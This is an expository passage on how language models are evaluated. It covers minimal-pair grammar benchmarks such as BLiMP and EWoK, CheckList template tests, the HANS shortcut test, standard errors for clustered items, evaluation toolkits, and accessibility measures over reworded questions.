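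A ranking can be useful before anyone settles this dispute. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He considers them broken but repairable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its competitors by a wide margin at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and the result set off the boom in deep learning. Researchers did not need a list of the network's abilities to see that the approach was worth pursuing. Competing language models differ more in their preparation than the ImageNet competitors did, so some researchers train all of them on a task before ranking them. Even Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on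 further questions from the same benchmark.

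## Sentence pairs that differ in one feature

Statistical analysis can only separate abilities that existing benchmarks happen to separate. A test designer can instead choose one ability and write items that depend on little else. Grammar tests usually use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested.

"Angela likes Connie" is grammatical and "Angela like Connie" is not. The evaluator runs both sentences through the language model, reads off the log-probability of each word given the words before it, and adds these up. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

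| Sentence | Angela | likes / like | Connie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angela likes Connie | −9.0 | −5.0 | −8.0 | −22.0 |
| Angela like Connie | −9.0 | −7.5 | −8.5 | −25.0 |

The grammatical sentence has the higher total, so the pair counts as a success. The difference of 3.0 means the model gives that sentence about 20 times the probability of the other (e³ ≈ 20), but the evaluator records only which total is higher. The model's score is the percentage of successes over many pairs, and random guessing would score 50%.

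A model passes an item by giving the correct sentence a higher probability than a closely matched incorrect one, but it may still make the same error when it generates text. In the example, "likes" is about 12 times as probable as "like" after "Angela", so a model that sampled words in proportion to these probabilities would write "Angela like" about once for every 12 times it wrote "Angela likes". That is a high error rate for a writer, yet the model could score 100% on the test. Both verbs are also improbable after "Angela" (0.7% and 0.06%), so in open-ended writing the model would nearly always continue in some other way, which the test does not examine.

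### Why the meanings must match

A sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The moons emerge" and the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, assigns the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, presumably because people write about one moon much more often than about several. A better test of grammar is to compare "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges", because the two have the same meaning.

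Hu and colleagues formalise this by imagining a writer who first chooses a message *m*, with probability P(*m*), and then makes a grammatical error with a small probability ε. If there are *K* equally likely errors, then approximately

P(correct sentence) = P(*m*) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one particular error) = P(*m*) × ε(1 − ε)/*K*

Dividing the grammatical sentence's probability by the ungrammatical one's cancels P(*m*) and leaves *K*/ε. If ε is 1% and *K* is 10, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable, whatever the sentences are about. If the two sentences express different messages, P(*m*) no longer cancels, and the grammatical sentence will be less probable than the ungrammatical one when its message is more than 1,000 times rarer.

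Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. As the account predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning. The difference between the two log-probabilities also correlated with how much more acceptable people found the grammatical sentence.

Other linguists object to using pairs. Leivada and colleagues point out that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, and argue that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold would separate good sentences from bad ones. No such threshold works well. When Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs,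 the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues' account predicts this overlap, because a grammatical sentence about something unusual can be less probable than a faulty one about something common. That is a good defence of the paired test, but it also means that probability alone is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is grammatical.

### BLiMP

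The best-known collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It covers 67 grammatical contrasts in English, grouped into 12 categories. The researchers wrote templates for the contrasts, and a program filled them with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 to make 1,000 pairs for each contrast. Twenty people then judged five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers dropped two further sets that failed this check.

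The table shows the percentage of pairs each test-taker got right, for seven of the categories and overall. The 5-gram model is a simple statistical program that predicts each word from the four before it.

| Category | Example (right / wrong) | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
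| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
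| All 12 categories | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context, and islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. GPT-2 was about as good as people at agreement but much worse at negative polarity items and islands.

The 5-gram model is a useful control because it captures no grammar beyond short phrases. It came within five points of GPT-2 on irregular forms, so GPT-2's 84.1% there is weak evidence of anything more than familiarity with common phrases. On reflexive pronouns, the 5-gram model did slightly worse than guessing, so GPT-2's near-perfect score is much stronger evidence.

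GPT-2 did well on subject-verb agreement, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake".

A category average can hide differences between the sets in it. Four BLiMP sets test whether a model distinguishes "that" from question words such as "what". These question words require a gap later in the sentence, such as the missing object of "find" in "Brett knew what many waiters find". The models mostly succeeded when the faulty sentence lacked a required gap, but failed when it had a gap it should not have. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about a grammatical rule from one set.

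Studies of models' internal workings suggest that some categories are more unified than others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) found that the three kinds of agreement in BLiMP rely on overlapping parts of a model, while the sets on quantifiers share very little. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) found a shared mechanism for sentences with gaps but none for negative polarity items.

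### Results since then

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles published up to July 2025 on the grammatical abilities of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Twenty-five of them reported BLiMP scores, which averaged 72%. This is below GPT-2's original score, probably because many researchers test very small models. The best model equalled or beat the human score in seven of the 11 categories compared.

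The order of difficulty has changed little. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for negative polarity items, quantifiers, islands and three other categories in which grammar interacts with meaning. Probing classifiers do not show the same differences between phenomena. Several models match people on ellipsis, the omission of words that the reader can supply, which makes it look like an exception, but BLiMP covers only a few special cases of it.

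Scores varied widely within each category, mostly because some models were better at everything. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign of a general grammatical ability. However, larger models and those trained on more text generally scored higher, and analyzing weak and strong models together strengthens a general factor, as it does for benchmark scores.

The human score may also be too low. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the usual figure of 88.6% comes from individuals who each judged only 335 pairs. They suggest that the score for the majority judgment, about 96%, may be more accurate. By that standard, fewer models have reached human level.

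Bazin and colleagues compared models trained on no more than 100 million words, because a child has heard roughly 50 million by the age of five. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Rarer constructions were harder. On PoSH-Bench, whose pairs test constructions that children seldom hear, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Its score on question formation was barely above chance, and training on 50 million words didn't help. GPT-2 also scores lower than GPT-BERT on BLiMP, so the harder constructions explain only part of the gap.

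Researchers have built similar tests for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish and other languages. One of the most recent, *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), has pairs for 50 phenomena in Romanian, including some that English lacks. Romanian requires a double negative, for example, so "nobody came" is *Nimeni nu a venit*, literally "nobody not has come". At least 50 native speakers judged each pair and chose the intended sentence 96% of the time.

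Two small models trained on Romanian scored 90% and 92% on these pairs, while two much larger multilingual models scored 82%. An earlier test limited to agreement had hidden most of this difference, with all four models scoring between 94% and 98%. Popa and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 generate thousands of pairs and kept the 5,942 that human judges unanimously accepted. The multilingual models scored 90% and 91% on the generated pairs. These pairs may be easier because the judges removed doubtful cases, or because language models tend to write sentences to which other language models assign high probability.

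### Pairs about the world

The same design can test knowledge of the world. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, use two contexts and two target sentences in each item. In one context, a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left. In the other, Ali turns right. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". Each target should be more probable after the context that makes it true. These invented log-probabilities show how the scoring works:

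| | The piano is right of Ali | The piano is left of Ali |
|---|---|---|
| After "Ali turns left" | −14.0 | −12.5 |
| After "Ali turns right" | −14.6 | −12.9 |

The evaluator compares the numbers within each column. The first target is more probable after the left turn, as it should be, but so is the second, which should be more probable after the right turn, so the model gets half a point. Comparing the same target in two contexts prevents a model from succeeding just because one target is a more common sentence. The target's length and the frequency of its words also cancel out.

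The EWoK dataset has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social relations to the properties of materials. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 models with public weights. The best scored 0.80, against 0.95 for people. The models did best on social interactions, such as whether somebody who is rude is insulting another person, with an average score of 0.86. They did worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62, against 0.96 for people. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

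Some of the models' errors had little to do with the concepts being tested. Ivanova and colleagues made five versions of the dataset with different names, objects and places, and two models' scores varied by as much as seven points between versions. Models also did worse on longer items. Differences between domains remained after the researchers controlled for sentence length, word frequency and item design, which is good evidence that the models were weaker on some subjects.

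The answer key needs checking too. The item "The cooler is inside the car. Chao cannot see the cooler" came from a template that makes sense for small objects in closed containers, but a cooler is large and cars have windows. In other cases the human judges were wrong. Many accepted that a bakery north of Chao would be to the south after Chao turned around.

### Length, word frequency and generated sentences

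As with answer options, the shorter sentence in a pair has an advantage. BLiMP keeps the two sentences equal in length, but it counts entries in its own vocabulary, where "visit" and "drop by" are one entry each. Models also split some words into several pieces, called tokens, and different models split them differently, so two sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

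*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark suite, divides each sentence's total log probability by its number of tokens. This can reverse the result. A sentence with a total of −24 over six tokens has a higher total than one with −26 over eight, but a lower average (−4.0 versus −3.25). Neither rule is right for every pair, so it is safest to choose pairs in which both sentences have the same number of tokens.

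Common words raise a sentence's probability whether or not they are grammatical. "Like" is more common than "likes", which works against the correct sentence about Angela and would favour the correct one if the subject were plural. A test that used only plural subjects would therefore flatter the models. Popa and colleagues corrected for both frequency and length with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

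SLOR = (log P(sentence) − sum of log P(each token on its own)) / number of tokens

A token's probability on its own is its frequency in a large body of text. The ratio measures how much more probable the tokens are, on average, in context than on their own.

The words after the one that differs can also decide the result. Warstadt and colleagues point out that "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous". A model could therefore give "The cats are numerous" the higher total probability even if it didn't rate "are" as more likely than "is" after "The cats". Comparing only the probabilities of the two verbs avoids this, but it works only for pairs that are identical up to the verb. The two methods gave similar results on BLiMP overall, though Transformer-XL did much worse on subject–verb agreement when whole sentences were compared.

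*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their implausible meanings and lack of structural variety. The implausibility matters less than the lack of variety because it affects both sentences in a pair. A thousand pairs from one template differ mainly in vocabulary, so they are closer to one item than to a thousand independent ones, and a high score may not carry over to sentences with other structures.

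### Asking the model directly

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the models to judge which sentences were good English. The models answered better when they saw both sentences than when they had to judge one alone. In general, the less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less the answers matched the probabilities.

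To answer such a question, a model must also understand what it means for a sentence to be good English, and reply in the required form. It can fail at either, so Hu and Levy argue that wrong answers do not prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models and holds that their behaviour directly reflects their competence. Hu and Levy reply that examples in the prompt, or a chance to reason before answering, can correct some errors, which suggests that the model already had the necessary information.

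EWoK, which tests knowledge of the world, gave similar results. In nearly all cases, models were more accurate when judged by the probabilities they assigned to sentences than by their answers to questions. Some models gave the same answer, such as "1", to every question.

The advantage of comparing probabilities over asking the model seems to depend on the model's size. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Comparing probabilities gave better results for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, while asking gave better results for the larger ones. Both methods gave high accuracy, but they often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only about 0.25.

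Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers drew on privileged access to its own probabilities. The answers matched those probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point, though privileged access should have produced a closer match. Song and colleagues conclude that what a model can report about grammar is real knowledge, but distinct from the knowledge it uses to assign probabilities. A large model's correct answers therefore do not guarantee that its probabilities favour the same sentences.

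Free software makes minimal-pair tests easy to run on open models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested seven such models on BLiMP with a package called minicons. BLiMP's sentence generator is also public, so researchers can make new pairs. Most commercial models do not expose the probabilities that the test needs. OpenAI removed access to them for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Without these probabilities, an evaluator can only ask the model which sentence is grammatical, and a wrong answer may reflect a problem with the question rather than with the model's grammar.

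## Template tests, one ability at a time

A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". A program fills the blanks from lists of words, as for BLiMP, to make hundreds of items that test the same ability. Minimal-pair tests work best when the evaluator can read a model's probabilities, but template tests need only its answers, so they also suit commercial systems that return nothing else.

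The method's present form comes from CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. Software engineers often test a program by giving it chosen inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at the code, and CheckList does the same with language models. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names, synonyms, typing errors or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The examples below come from a test of Google's system for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

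| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple sentences with known answers | "I can't say I recommend the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not affect the answer | Replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the answer one way, if at all | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

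In invariance and directional tests, the tester compares the system's answers before and after changing the text, so nobody has to label the texts first. However, a system can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

Templates also let the tester swap a single word to find the cause of an error. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the names reversed, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time. When the job was "secretary", it wrongly chose the woman more often than the man.

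### High accuracy and failed tests

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa, two research models fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on film reviews. BERT classified 92.7% of the reviews in its benchmark correctly, and RoBERTa 94.8%. The table shows the percentage of items each system failed in four negation tests.

| Example and right answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
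|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" (positive or neutral) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "This aircraft is not private" (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (positive or neutral) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" (negative) | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

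BERT did badly on three of the four tests, but one of those three, the test on neutral sentences, is poor evidence about negation. BERT and RoBERTa had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", and they also failed most neutral sentences without a negation, such as "The company is Australian". Of the other three tests, BERT failed most items in two, while RoBERTa passed most items in all three.

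About 18% of the film reviews contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. A model can often classify a real review correctly without working out what the negation applies to, because the review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion that the template sentences mostly lack.

Other tasks gave similar results. BERT was 91% accurate at recognising duplicate questions but failed 98% of the items that required it to distinguish "before" from "after". A larger BERT model with a high score on reading comprehension failed every item of the form "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?"

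Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment system, which already had an in-house benchmark for negation. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many errors it had not known about. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many errors the team would have found in five hours of its usual testing.

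In the second study, 18 people from industry and universities each spent two hours looking for errors in the BERT model that recognises duplicate questions. A third of them worked unaided, a third received a list of abilities to test, and the rest received the list and the template software. The table gives averages per person.

| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
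| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious errors found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants judged the seriousness of the errors themselves, but a new person who rated the errors afterwards got nearly the same totals. Most of the benefit came from the list of abilities. The templates multiplied the number of items per test by 40 but raised the number of serious errors only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference too small to confirm with six people in each group.

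### Newer models

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) adapted CheckList's tests for two newer models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Negation was the weakest category in question answering. With no examples or background text in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 66% of the negation items and Gemini 60%, while both passed at least 70% in every other category. Each category has only 50 items, so the 66% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The answer key is also questionable. Racharak and colleagues state that adding a negation should reverse the answer, but one of their examples changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing.

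In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on more recent models. They used grammatical rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, which gave 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?", and any other city was an acceptable answer. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. In the rest, the models repeated the answer that the negation had ruled out.

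These rates do not mean that the models misread half of all negations. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of India, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. But that can't easily explain why models tended to have a default answer to negated questions of a given type, and were especially likely to repeat the original answer when it matched that default.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation is a prefix, such as "un-", or the word "not". A test that uses only one form can't support a conclusion about negation in general.

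### HANS

A tester can also write templates to expose a suspected shortcut. The classic example is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). It tests natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence implies another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models predicted an implication whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge".

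Models could learn this shortcut from the training examples of MNLI, the standard benchmark for the task, where 2,158 cases supported it and only 261 contradicted it. MNLI's test items resemble its training examples, so a model could use the shortcut and still score well.

HANS tests for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. In one, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, as when a model concludes from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. In the other, the second sentence is a complete clause from the first, as in concluding from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 items from each template. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, because a model could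 reject an implausible sentence, such as "The book read the student", without comparing it with the other sentence in the pair. They also used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI's training examples.

All four models in the study were nearly always right when the shortcuts gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when they didn't, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on items that swapped the subject and object. *UNMASK* (2026) similarly reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on items where the word-overlap shortcut gave the wrong answer.

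Scores this far below chance are strong evidence of a shortcut, because random guessing would be right about half the time. People recruited online got 76% of a sample of HANS right, while three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants did about equally well whether the answer was yes or no, so the shortcuts did not seem to be why they found HANS hard.

Later models did better, though unevenly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got 100% of the misleading items based on word overlap right, 73.5% of those based on unbroken runs of words, and 80% of those based on complete clauses. Small models can still do poorly. Kumon and Yanaka measured Gemma 3 1B at 52.3% on HANS, close to guessing.

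### Building a test of negation

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know whether a model can apply a negation to a positive verb when it classifies sentiment. This ability is narrow enough for two people to agree on which sentences test it. The template is "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}", with these fillers:

| Blank | Fillers |
|---|---|
| Negation (5) | don't, do not, really don't, no longer, can't say I |
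| Verb (8) | like, love, enjoy, admire, appreciate, value, adore, recommend |
| Thing (10) | food, coffee, service, staff, room, view, music, garden, menu, decor |

A program fills the template with every combination of the listed words, which gives 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 sentences. The evaluator then reads a sample and decides which answers to accept. Somebody who says "I don't love the food" might still quite like it, so it is fairest to accept both "negative" and "neutral" and count "positive" as a failure.

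The test also needs a control set without negation. Replacing the five negations with "really", "certainly", "do", "still" and "can say I" gives 400 sentences of similar length, all of them positive. A third set combines the negations with negative verbs such as "hate", and here only the answer "negative" counts as a failure. Together, the three sets separate the ability from several simpler rules that a model might follow:

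| Rule | "I don't enjoy the food" | "I really enjoy the food" | "I don't hate the food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the verb alone | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Treat any negation as negative | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always answer "negative" | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Apply the negation to the verb | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Suppose the model labels 80 of the 400 negated sentences positive and misclassifies 8 of the 400 control sentences. Its failure rate is 20% with negation and 2% without. The model can evidently handle the verbs and the task, so negation probably causes most of the failures.

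The evaluator should also count the failures for each filler, because the overall failure rate can hide differences between them. If the model fails 20% of all the sentences, and 64 of its 80 failures contain "can't say I", it fails 80% of the sentences with that phrase and 5% of the others.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample of all the items that it could have contained. If the items are independent, the standard error of a failure rate *p* on *n* items is

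SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the negation test, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, in each direction, from 16% to 24%.

Template items are not independent, because they share words. A model that fails one sentence with "can't say I" will probably fail others. In the extreme case, it fails all 80 sentences with that phrase and passes the other 320. Its failure rate is 20%, but the 400 sentences effectively test only five phrases, and adding a sixth could change that rate considerably.

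If the items fall into groups of *m*, and results within a group have an average correlation of *ρ* (rho), the standard error becomes approximately

SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Each negation appears in 80 sentences. Even a correlation of 0.1 within these groups would triple the margin of error, from 4 points to about 12, and a correlation of 1 would raise it to about 35. If sentences with the same verb also tended to fail together, the uncertainty would be greater still.

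Real benchmarks have the same problem. DROP asks several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each mathematics question in several languages. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on DROP and nearly doubled it on MGSM.

Adding new negations and sentence structures to the negation test would therefore help much more than adding more nouns, which would help little. The formula would still leave out some uncertainty, because the evaluator chose the fillers instead of drawing them at random from everything people say.

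Comparing two models item by item is more precise than comparing their overall failure rates. Suppose a second model fails 15% of the negated sentences. If the evaluator treats the results as separate samples, the 5-point difference has a margin of 5.3 points, so it could be due to chance. If the two models' results on individual items correlate at 0.5, an item-by-item comparison reduces the margin to 3.7 points. Both margins assume independent items, so shared words would widen them. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that calculates such margins from item-by-item results.

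### Evaluation toolkits

Evaluators can run such tests with a general toolkit, which stores the items, puts each one into a fixed prompt, sends it to the model, scores the answer and keeps a log. For the negation test, the prompt might ask whether the sentence is positive, negative or neutral. Another researcher could use the log to check, for example, that the scoring program had not counted the answer "not positive" as "positive".

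The lm-evaluation-harness, developed by Biderman and colleagues, can run any benchmark and supplies default settings for each one, while HELM prescribes which benchmarks to use. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, has a function for calculating the ordinary standard error. Evaluators who also record each item's template and fillers can later account for groups of items that share them.

Different toolkits can give different results for the same benchmark. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison in which three versions of MMLU, from HELM, the lm-evaluation-harness and the benchmark's creators, gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. Irregular items also cause trouble, such as an ARC question with five options instead of four and three HumanEval problems that lack the example tests included in the others.

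The number of worked examples in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models on HANS and other inference benchmarks. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples and much better with one. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With three examples, it answered yes to nearly everything, so its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on the misleading word-overlap items and rose from 66.9% to 100% on the items where the shortcut works. The average of the two only fell from 53.8% to 51.8%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the change.

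Asking for step-by-step reasoning also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4's score on the misleading items about complete clauses from 80% to 94%, but lowered its score on those about unbroken runs of words from 73.5% to 61.3%.

The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Lowering it makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. It is better to ask each question several times and average the scores, though repeated answers to the same 400 sentences still provide no information about how the model handles other sentences.

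### Odd sentences and missing tests

Filling blanks mechanically produces some strange sentences, such as "I no longer admire the coffee". A model might fail on such a sentence just because it is strange, though a matched control ("I still admire the coffee") helps to detect this. Unusual sentences can be hard for people too. The online participants got 76% of the HANS items right, while people from the same pool had scored 92% on MNLI. CheckList's invariance and directional tests partly avoid the problem because they can start from real texts.

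A grid also covers only what its author thinks of. Microsoft's team suggested tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered, including opinions inside hashtags ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). Specialised lists help with particular tasks. HateCheck, for example, has 29 kinds of test for hate speech detectors, and *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses language models to write new items for those tests.

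Passing such tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. The commercial sentiment systems correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this does not mean the systems are fair. The sentences are so simple that only a very biased system would fail.

### Training on the template

A developer who learns that a model fails a template can add similar sentences to its training data. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used this approach to diagnose why models fail. One of their tests added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of natural-language-inference items, because models tended to treat any negation word as a sign of contradiction. Fine-tuning one model on 100 such items closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on this test and on the original benchmark, where its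 score stayed high. The failure therefore came mainly from a lack of suitable training examples. Fine-tuning hardly helped with misspelled words, which suggests a more basic weakness in the models.

A model can close the gap without learning the ability. In the same study, 100 examples also closed the gap on a test of numerical reasoning, but three simple rules could answer more than 80% of that test correctly. For example, 35% of its items had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral". The model's accuracy on the original benchmark also fell substantially.

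McCoy and colleagues tried a similar remedy for HANS. After training on 30,000 additional items from the same templates, most of the models did very well. The researchers then repeated the training with some templates left out and tested BERT on those. It succeeded on several but got 0% of the passive sentences right when the answer was yes. The answer to every passive sentence in its training had been no, so BERT had probably learned to answer no whenever a sentence was passive.

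Yoon and colleagues found the same problem in a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. After ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions, the model changed its answer on 97% of further questions from the same benchmark, up from 58%. However, it did this largely by giving stock answers. The share of its answers that differed from the most common one of their type fell from 91% to 8%. When its usual answer to negated questions was the one it had to avoid, it changed its answer in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before the training. To detect this, evaluators need items for which the stock answer is wrong and templates not used in training.

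## Rewording and altering the questions

A model can learn a stock answer from training on a template, or memorize the answer to a benchmark question it has seen often enough. Evaluators check for this by changing questions the model already gets right. Rewording a question without changing its correct answer shows how reliably the model gives that answer. Altering the question so that the correct answer or the rules change shows whether the model has a method or only recalls the original answer.

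The question "What is 27 + 62?" can be reworded as "Add 62 to 27" without changing the answer, 89. It can also be altered to ask for the sum in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus two makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. A model that has learned to carry only has to do so at a different point, while a model that has memorised sums will probably answer 89.

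### Accessibility

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) test a model on many rewordings of each question and count how many it gets right, whereas CheckList's invariance tests check only that the answer stays the same. They define a question's accessibility as the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen wording correctly. If the model gets 7 of 10 wordings right, the estimated accessibility is 0.7.

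Suppose that model A has an accessibility of 0.7 on every question. Model B has an accessibility of 1 on 70% of the questions and 0 on the rest. Both get 70% of randomly worded questions right, so an average can't tell them apart. To separate them, Faghih and colleagues use two measures, where *p* is a question's accessibility and *k* is the number of wordings tried:

Access@*k* (at least one success) = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

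Reliable@*k* (success every time) = average of *p*ᵏ

| | One try | At least one of two | Both of two | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 91% | 49% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A is better for writing code that an automatic test will check, because it can try again after a failure. Model B is better when nobody checks the answers.

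The difference also shows on a graph of the share of questions whose accessibility is at least a given level. Model A's line stays at 100% up to a level of 0.7 and then drops to zero, while model B's stays at 70% throughout. The area under each line equals the mean accessibility, 0.7. Faghih and colleagues prove that if two models have the same mean and their lines cross only once, the model whose line is higher at the right-hand end does at least as well on Reliable@*k*, and no better on Access@*k*, for every *k*.

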